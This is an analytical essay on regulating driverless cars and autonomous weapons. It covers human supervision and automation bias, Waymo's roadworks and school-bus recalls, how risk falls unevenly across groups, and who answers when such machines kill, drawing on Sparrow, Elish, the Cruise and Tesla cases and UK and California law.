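Several rules set lower requirements for a machine if a person supervises it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 exempts many supervised defensive weapons, including Patriot-type systems, from senior review, and MIL-STD-882E waives code analysis for some software if a person must complete its commands. Neither the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor a treaty requirement for human control would by itself show how many errors the person catches.

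Suppose targeting software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A hurried reviewer catches 10 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 1 per cent of the right ones. A careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 5 per cent of the right ones.

| Arrangement | Wrong targets attacked | Right targets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 50 | 0 |
| Hurried reviewer | 45 | about 10 |
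| Careful reviewer | 10 | about 48 |
| Hurried reviewer, software with twice as many errors | 90 | 9 |

Both the hurried reviewer and the careful one satisfy a rule that merely requires human approval. The outcome in the last row is worse than having no reviewer, and it could happen if officials accepted weaker software because a person would be checking it. Uber made a similar trade when it relied on its driver instead of Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

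By October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias, and a May 2025 draft from the Geneva talks asked states to detect and correct this bias. Training is worthwhile, but a regulator should also want to know how often supervisors catch the machine's errors. Airport X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons among the scans of real bags to test whether screeners notice. Similarly, an army could add false targets to a reviewer's queue during exercises, and a car company could stage hazards for its safety drivers on a track. If supervisors catch few of these, the regulator should judge the machine as if it had no supervisor.

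This test would rule out human approval as a safeguard for some weapons. A sailor who has five seconds for each incoming missile can't investigate any of them, so protection for airliners and friendly jets has to come from limits on where the gun operates and what it may fire at.

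## Is a better average enough?

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways, because the cars kept entering lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents. It also reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A regulator who judged the cars only by that average would have had little reason to act.

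Waymo's recall filings cover most of the story. The company made one in June, which the federal regulator published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported the contents of another from November. Together with the DMV's statements, they give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
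| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo suspends freeway trips |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway trips resume from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more cars enter closed lanes |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic in San Francisco |
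| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles, with no remedy yet |

In the May incidents, the software either didn't recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding another hazard. A passenger told CBS News that his car sped up past the construction signs, and police chased it. The June update was meant to help the cars recognise roadworks better and slow down when they might be in them. In August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego.

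The DMV concluded in November that Waymo's cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing the crews and equipment in the closed lanes, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets but continued to operate on city streets.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the incidents were harmless. At least 24 cars entered closed zones, and 24 entries without a collision are consistent with a 12 per cent chance of one each time, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Seven of the cars entered in one region on one day, so there were fewer than 24 independent trials. The 82 per cent figure doesn't help much either, because it relies on human crash rates that exclude freeways.

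### Errors a careful driver wouldn't make

A clean twenty-year record doesn't excuse a driver who speeds through a line of cones. What he did is evidence of what he might do next, and the crew behind the line relied on drivers to treat the cones as a barrier. The same reasoning applies to a driverless car that does this, and the car may have other strange faults that haven't shown up yet.

Waymo's cars have made several errors of this kind. On faster roads they could slow for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, for intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then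 temporarily obstructed the officer.

The school-bus case shows how such an error can arise. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 police citations and no collisions. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

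The update may not have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents federal investigators are examining happened after the update. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. An American association of school transport officials estimated in 2024, from a survey of bus drivers, that motorists do this illegally more than 40 million times a year. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do it and still decided on a recall. The company could have argued that its cars were no worse than people, but it treated the behaviour as a defect.

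### One flaw in every car

The June and school-bus filings both estimate that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

A flaw shared by every car matters even when the average is good. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region, and a driverless fleet would kill an average of 20. In nine years out of ten the fleet kills nobody, and in the tenth a bad update kills 200 people in a day. The fleet still causes 80 per cent fewer deaths over time. A government might reasonably accept it, but it would want each update to go to 5 per cent of the cars first. If engineers catch the fault at that stage, the bad update kills 10 people, and the yearly average falls from 20 to 1.

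### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had come out from behind a tall SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo says in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using a computer model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy. The NTSB reports that her injuries were minor and didn't require a trip to hospital.

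If the model is right, the car reacted much better than a person would have. But safety experts told Axios that context, judgment and experience also prevent crashes. The car was within two blocks of a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down before any child appeared.

Driving slightly slower would have mattered, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph over a given distance would stop within that distance from just under 16 mph. Driving past 400 metres of parked cars takes about seven seconds longer at 15 mph than at 17. Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver in the same situation doesn't show whether that driver would have been going 17 mph.

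Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that local people disagreed after the crash, with some calling for the service to be suspended and some advocates defending the company.

### Who bears the risk

An average can improve while some people become less safe. In the invented city below, with a million residents and 5,000 road workers, driverless cars cut total deaths by 60 per cent but handle roadworks poorly.

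| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Driverless cars everywhere | Driverless cars kept away from roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 70 | 20 | 22 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 25 | 12 | 12 |
| Road workers | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 39 |

Road workers share in the general gain because they also drive and walk, but this lowers each worker's yearly risk by only about 6 in 100,000, while their risk at work rises by 60 in 100,000. They also have no say in whether a robotaxi company operates where they work, and they get only a small part of the benefit.

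Keeping the cars away from roadworks leads to two more deaths among people in cars, because human drivers make some of the trips instead. But it returns the workers to their old level of risk, so no group is worse off than before. Even if total deaths had risen slightly, to 42, the restriction would still have been defensible, because it avoids putting a small group at greater risk to make everyone else safer. It is harder to say how many extra deaths would be too many, and engineers can't decide that by themselves.

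Real-world data are encouraging for pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians over Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. There seems to be no comparable figure for road workers, and the closed-lane incidents are a reason to want one.

### Limits on place and conditions

None of these objections requires taking driverless cars off every road. If the cars make bizarre errors at roadworks, a regulator can keep them off freeways until the errors stop. A shared software flaw is a reason to limit fleet size and release updates in stages, and the danger to children is a reason for lower speeds near schools. California's new rules suit this approach. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that the department can now restrict the size of a company's fleet, where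 and how fast its cars drive, and in what weather.

A limit works only if the car can tell when it applies. Waymo's cars were already supposed to stay out of closed lanes, but entered them because they didn't recognise the closures, so a rule against entering roadworks would have changed nothing. A car can easily tell whether its route includes a freeway, which is probably the best defence of a ban that also covers thousands of miles of open freeway.

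Limits can also help a company regain trust if it knows how to get them lifted. The DMV says its restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This demand is reasonable because an earlier fix failed. Injury rates can't show whether the next fix works, because they mostly reflect ordinary driving.

Residents also see crashes rather than crash rates. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in the city tripled last year as the fleet grew, although its analysis of federal data shows that crashes per mile are falling.

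### How safe people say the cars must be

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They described different levels of traffic risk to different people, for either driverless or ordinary cars, and asked whether the risk was acceptable. They fitted a curve for each type of car and compared the risks that equal shares of people accepted. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the current traffic risk.

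Applied to American roads in 2025, these answers give very different targets:

| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles | Yearly deaths if all US driving matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | 1.10 | 36,640 |
| Four to five times as safe | 0.22 to 0.28 | 7,300 to 9,200 |
| 100 times as safe | 0.011 | about 370 |

Waymo's injury crash rate is already five to six times lower than its estimate for human drivers, so it would meet the lower standard for injuries. To show that it met the higher standard for deaths, a company would have to drive about 27 billion miles without a fatality.

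In a 2021 paper reporting three studies with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan also found that many consumers would not switch to a driverless car unless it met an extremely high safety standard, which the researchers thought might be unrealistic. Their explanations were that people are averse to relying on algorithms and that most drivers think they drive better than average, so a car slightly safer than the average driver looks like a step down. They found both tendencies hard to shift, and suggested that advocates might be wrong to sell the cars mainly on safety.

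The second tendency isn't entirely a mistake. Most drivers can be safer than average (the mean, not the median) if a few very dangerous drivers cause a large share of the deaths. A sober driver who rejects a car that is 10 per cent safer than average may therefore be judging her own risk correctly, although many people surely overrate themselves.

Another explanation is that people accept less risk when they have less control over it. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr estimated from accident and economic data that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. His figure was crude, but a pedestrian's risk from a driverless car is closer to an imposed one than a passenger's is, and surveys of potential buyers provide little evidence of what people outside the car would accept.

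More recent work suggests that people also judge a driverless car's crashes differently from a human driver's. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2025 on three experiments in which 5,541 participants read about crashes that were not the driverless car's fault. Participants more readily imagined how the car could have avoided the crash than how a human driver in the same position could have. The American motoring organisation AAA reported in February 2025 that about six in ten drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, while 13 per cent would trust one to carry them, up from 9 per cent a year earlier.

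### What the caution costs

Kalra and Groves's argument for an early launch applies here too, because meeting the safety demands in the surveys would delay the launch and lead to more deaths. If cars twice as safe as the average driver covered a tenth of American miles, they would save about 1,800 lives a year. Waiting ten years until the cars were five times as safe would mean about 18,000 deaths that an early launch would have prevented. The lives saved would be harder to see than the deaths robotaxis caused, because newspapers would name the victims and nobody can identify the people who were saved.

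This is a strong argument against a general ban, and against making a 100-fold improvement a condition of launch. It is much weaker against California's restriction. Suppose Waymo's cars would have driven a million freeway miles a week without the restriction. At the national death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths a year over that distance, so the restriction would lead to less than one additional death a year even if the cars would have prevented every death. Waymo can also keep testing and learning on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The number of preventable deaths would grow with the fleet, so a restriction that made sense for 4,488 vehicles would need a better justification for a million.

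### Errors no soldier would make

In war, the same question is whether fewer civilian deaths overall could justify using a weapon that sometimes attacks something no soldier would mistake for a target, such as an ambulance with an unusual roof rack.

The law of war gives the average some weight through the duty to take feasible precautions. If an autonomous weapon would spare more civilians than an air crew, an officer who has both available has a legal reason to use the weapon. But the duty applies to each attack, so she has to judge the harm she can expect from that attack. A hundred earlier attacks that harmed no civilians don't excuse one that is likely to hit a school.

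Suppose an army makes 800 attacks in open country and 200 in villages. Human crews kill civilians in 2 per cent of the attacks in open country and 12 per cent of those in villages. The weapon does so in 0.5 per cent of the attacks in open country and 16 per cent of those in villages.

| Who or what attacks | Attacks that kill civilians, open country | Attacks that kill civilians, villages | Total |
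|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews everywhere | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Autonomous weapon everywhere | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Weapon in open country, crews in villages | 4 | 24 | 28 |

The weapon has the better average, but using it everywhere makes villagers a third more likely to die in an attack. Limiting it to open country protects them and also results in the fewest civilian deaths overall. An army that knew only the averages would miss this, so there is good reason to demand error rates for each setting before accepting a claim that a weapon spares civilians.

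Strange errors are also more dangerous in war than on the road. An enemy who discovers that a weapon attacks ambulances with roof racks can provoke the error repeatedly, so it may not stay rare. Many copies of the weapon may also make the same error before anyone notices, whereas a pilot who realises he has hit an ambulance can warn other pilots.

Driverless cars and autonomous weapons also put different people at risk. Nearly everyone who might be hit by a driverless car also gains from safer roads. An autonomous weapon mostly protects the soldiers who use it, while the civilians near its targets usually live in another country and can't vote against it. A lower average could still benefit them, because it would mean fewer deadly attacks. But they would have good reason to distrust an average that the attacking army had calculated and kept secret.

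### What people think of autonomous weapons

Most people say they oppose these weapons. Ipsos surveyed adults in 26 countries in December 2018 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and found 61 per cent opposed to using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22 per cent in favour. Of those opposed, 66 per cent said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 per cent said the weapons would be unaccountable. A second survey two years later, in 28 countries, also found 61 per cent opposed. The campaign commissioned both surveys, but the question was fairly neutral and explained how the weapons differ from piloted drones.

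Campaigners use such results to argue that the weapons offend the "dictates of public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties on war since 1899 and protects people in cases the treaties don't cover.

Michael Horowitz, who later worked on Directive 3000.09, tested how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons was. He ran two survey experiments with Americans, published in 2016. Support for developing the weapons rose when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and people became much more willing to use them to protect American troops. He concluded that researchers should be modest in their claims about public opinion on a technology that few people know.

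In a later experiment, reported in 2024, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether they believed the weapons made more errors than systems with human operators. They found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition, and no significant effect from worries about who would be responsible. These results are hard to reconcile with the Ipsos answers about a moral line. People may choose a principle from a pollster's list of reasons and still change their minds when they learn that the machine makes fewer mistakes.

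If so, a good safety record could win considerable support for autonomous weapons, at least in the countries that use them. But Horowitz and Rosendorf's team surveyed Americans, who are unlikely to be near a target, so the answers are a poor guide to what a family in the valley would accept.

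## Who answers when the machine harms someone?

After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. A robotaxi has no safety driver, and an officer who launches an autonomous munition may be miles away when it selects a target hours later. When one of these machines kills someone it should not have, it can be hard to identify anyone who did something wrong. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and some think it is reason enough to keep autonomous weapons out of war.

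### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument for that conclusion comes from *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007). Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that an army fights justly only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. An army that kills with nobody answerable treats its enemies "like vermin", he writes, and relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Rules such as the ban on attacking civilians also do little if nobody can say whose action broke them. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that would make this the normal case.

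He imagines an aircraft, directed by advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. It attacks for a reason of its own, perhaps because prisoners would take too much effort to guard. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow considers whom a court could fairly try instead:

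- The programmers would deserve blame if they had been careless. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. The more it learns from experience, the less they can predict or control it, and blaming them becomes like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commanding officer accepts some risk when she orders an attack, just as she does with artillery shells that may land off target. But a shell doesn't choose where to land. If the aircraft really chooses, her orders only influence it, and punishing her for its choice would be unfair.
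- The aircraft itself could be blameworthy only if people could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer. A machine whose suffering moved us as a person's does would be a moral person too. Losing it in battle would then be as bad as losing a soldier, which defeats the purpose of sending it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders don't control but are too young to be held responsible for them. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because an army would have to either hold no one responsible for the deaths they cause, which wrongs the victims, or punish an officer for something she didn't control.

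Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He accepts that commanders answer for existing weapons that sometimes go astray. A loitering munition that mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher does not act on reasons of its own, so commanders answer for it as they do for artillery. He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem only until combat becomes too fast for people. Even with that requirement, a pilot who fires because software has labelled an aircraft as hostile relies on a judgment she may be unable to check.

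### Replies to Sparrow

Sparrow's aircraft has to be independent enough to clear the officer of blame, but not so independent that it deserves the blame itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later paper in the same journal, argues that this is incoherent. Either the machine makes real decisions and answers for them, or its behaviour comes from decisions made by the people behind it, who answer for it. Child soldiers are a good counterexample, because a ten-year-old with a rifle makes real choices and most people would not put him on trial. But that doesn't show software is in the same position. A network that mistakes a lorry for a launcher has made a classification error, which is very different from deciding to shoot a prisoner.

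Some philosophers suggest that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever harm the weapon causes. Blaming her would then be less unfair, since she volunteered, but agreeing to take the blame doesn't make her guilty, and a state could probably always find an officer willing to volunteer. The risk she knowingly runs is a better basis for holding her responsible. An officer who launches a munition with a 1 in 500 chance of hitting a civilian vehicle chooses to run that risk at that place and time, even though she doesn't choose the vehicle. Her superiors or a court can require her to justify that choice. Officials who accepted the risk in writing can answer for their decision in the same way.

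The state as a whole can also answer for the harm. One team designs the software, another tests it and an official approves it, and each may do a reasonable job even if the finished weapon is too dangerous. The state can explain what happened, compensate the victim's family and withdraw the weapon. It can't suffer punishment in Sparrow's sense, and taxpayers would pay any fine, but the family would at least learn who was responsible and why.

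Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), accept Sparrow's assumptions about just war but deny that responsibility is the crucial question. An engineer may rightly build a bridge that will survive all but the rarest floods, and if such a flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame for the deaths. They think an autonomous weapon can be acceptable on similar terms if regulators control its design and it distributes risk fairly. The argument is more convincing for bridges, because the people who might die also use them, whereas civilians in the valley benefit much less from the munition.

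Defenders of autonomous weapons also say that the accountability gap is no wider than with other complex weapons. In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building that the Taliban held. People made every decision in that attack, but the US military prosecuted no one, on the ground that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. It did discipline 16 people.

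The comparison is fair, but it mainly shows how wide the accountability gap already is. Autonomy could widen it if commanders learn to blame the machine. In *On the moral responsibility of military robots*, Hellström (2012) expected this tendency to grow as robots became more independent. Autonomy could also narrow the gap, because a machine can record everything its sensors detected, while a frightened soldier may misremember the event or lie about it.

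### Commanders, states and intent

Under the doctrine of command responsibility in the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a commander is guilty of crimes by troops under her control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have the culprits punished. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because it makes a commander answer for someone else's crime, and software can't commit crimes.

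An officer who sends a munition over a market to kill shoppers is still as guilty as if she had shot them. But the ICC's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so carelessness is not enough. Everyone who approved the army's plan to use 2,000 loitering munitions could expect about four of them to hit civilian vehicles, but nobody wanted this or knew which flights would go wrong. Unless the expected harm was clearly excessive compared with the military advantage, probably nobody has committed a war crime. National military law can punish negligence, but the consequences may be mild, as they were after Kunduz.

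A state is responsible for violations of the law of war by its armed forces and owes compensation for them, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Skipping a weapons review would be one such violation. But a mistaken attack can be lawful if the attackers took every feasible precaution, and then the state owes the victim's family no compensation.

Families also have few ways to enforce a claim on their own. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives sued the American government and the makers of the ship's air defence system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because the deaths had resulted from combat. Iran took its own case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

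### The nearest human

Herzberg's family settled with Uber within two weeks of the Tempe crash. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

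*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) described the pattern before anyone had charged Vasquez. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute in New York, took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although she had limited control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

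Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators switched off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But a valve had stuck open, the control room gave misleading information about the cooling water, and managers had put up with problems with a clogged pipe for weeks. By contrast, when the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public blamed the manufacturer. Those accidents became news nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the software. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of unfair blame soon after a highly publicised accident. Within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault.

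Vasquez fits the description only partly, because she was streaming television instead of watching the road. But Uber had removed safeguards that might have made up for her mistake, and she alone faced charges. Sparrow's fear that an officer would be punished for a machine's choice is a military version of the same problem.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

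Cruise staff showed officials a video the next day but didn't tell them about the dragging. The company later said it had played the whole recording, while California's DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that employees had known about the dragging and had relied on the video to show it, but a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings.

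| Authority | Outcome for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended its permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty in 2024 for withholding information |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports |
| US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, after Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation |

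General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, before driverless service had resumed in California. Cruise's fines total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a carmaker, and were for what it told officials, not how its car drove. Losing the permits mattered far more, and regulators could suspend them without proving a crime.

### Tesla before a jury

Civil courts can also divide responsibility between a person and a company, as a jury in Miami did in August 2025. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S at about 62 mph in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. He was reportedly looking for a phone he had dropped when the car hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate.

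The jurors found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. According to Michigan Public (2025), they set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argues that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce what it owes from $243 million to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times the whole compensation, which is far above the $200 million the jury awarded.

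In February 2026, a judge rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict. The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* quotes the company's position that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) makes the same case to the appeals court, noting that the jury held the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. That objection is reasonable against the punitive award but weaker against the compensation, because Tesla's share already excludes the 67 per cent assigned to McGee. The appeal was still pending in summer 2026.

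Other cases have ended without a verdict. Tesla had settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits by early 2026, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. In July, Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported that Tesla had since settled a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving its Full Self-Driving system. In September, Tesla settled another over a car that had hit a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Settlements pay families sooner but leave no public finding on whether the system was defective.

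### A company in the driver's place

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a company to be made responsible in advance for how each approved car drives itself. This "authorised self-driving entity" is usually the car's maker or software developer. The person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. That protection ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out, so a badly designed handover could still leave the user with the blame.

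The company faces civil sanctions, and ministers can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Under a 2018 law, victims claim from the car's insurer without having to prove which company was at fault, and the insurer can then claim against whoever was. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a law firm's summary, says ministers can order companies to compensate road users even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

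This arrangement answers much of Sparrow's worry for cars, because the company agrees to the role, profits from it and can change the software. But it is not yet working law. The published text marks the driver's protection as "prospective", meaning it is not in force, and in June 2026 ministers were still consulting on the safety principles.

### Tickets for an empty seat

In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. They let it go because, as they wrote on Facebook, "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". Since July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), a copy of the law, gives the company 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV. The company may contest the notice, and the notice does not create a presumption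 that the car is unsafe.

The notice carries no fine. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who calls it "an indirect mechanism to enforcement" because the DMV considers the notices when deciding whether a company may keep operating. The DMV investigates each notice and can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company can't fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026). This system suits a fleet better than fines would. Waymo's $65,065 in San Francisco parking fines in 2024 probably didn't change how its cars park, but the freeway ban stopped its driverless freeway service statewide.

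California also requires companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or equivalent funds. The Miami jury valued one death and one severe injury at $129 million, about 26 times as much. Waymo's parent could pay that, but a small start-up might go bankrupt and leave the victims with only the insurance money.

### Answering for a car and for a weapon

| | Driverless cars in the US and Britain | Autonomous weapons |
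|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Police and safety agencies independent of the company | Usually the armed force that made the attack |
| Are findings published? | Usually, though Tesla blacks out its crash descriptions | Sometimes, often as a summary |
| Who can sue | Victims and their families | Foreign families rarely can, and American soldiers generally can't sue their own government |
| Who can withdraw permission | A regulator that doesn't run the cars | The armed force or its own government |

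Outsiders can learn more about driverless car crashes than about accidents with autonomous weapons. The NTSB published a second-by-second account of the Tempe crash, while public accounts of how a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant White conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. Robotaxi companies must report their crashes, so the Los Angeles Times could examine the 186 that Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County this year for *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The Waymo was stationary in 82 of them. According to the California DMV, the state's new rules also require data on miles travelled, which should make it easier to calculate crash rates for companies that don't volunteer their mileage.

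These arrangements affect how dangerous a machine will be, and therefore whether it is acceptable. Suppose a known fault will kill five people unless the operator spends $10 million to fix it. If the operator would owe $5 million in damages for each death, fixing the fault costs less than paying the $25 million. An army that makes condolence payments of $5,000 per death would avoid only $25,000 in payments by fixing it, so civilians have to rely on its officers' conscience and respect for the law. Many officers have both, but they also have other things to spend the money on.

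Investigations also produce the evidence needed to judge whether a machine is safe. A regulator can check a driverless car's safety case against crash reports and withdraw permission to operate if the reports contradict it. Nobody outside an army can check an autonomous weapon this way if the army keeps the weapon's mistaken attacks secret, so its claimed error rate deserves less trust than the same figure from a robotaxi company.

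Sparrow is right that victims are owed an answer, but he sets the standard too high by requiring that a court could fairly punish some individual. It seems enough that the people who could have prevented a death must explain it, compensate the family and face someone with the power to stop them. Driverless cars in California come fairly close to meeting this standard, while an army using autonomous weapons abroad usually falls well short. An army could do much better by keeping sensor records of every attack, admitting outside investigators and compensating the victims of its mistakes even when the attack was lawful. Ordinary air strikes often fail the same test, and their victims have just as good a claim to an answer.
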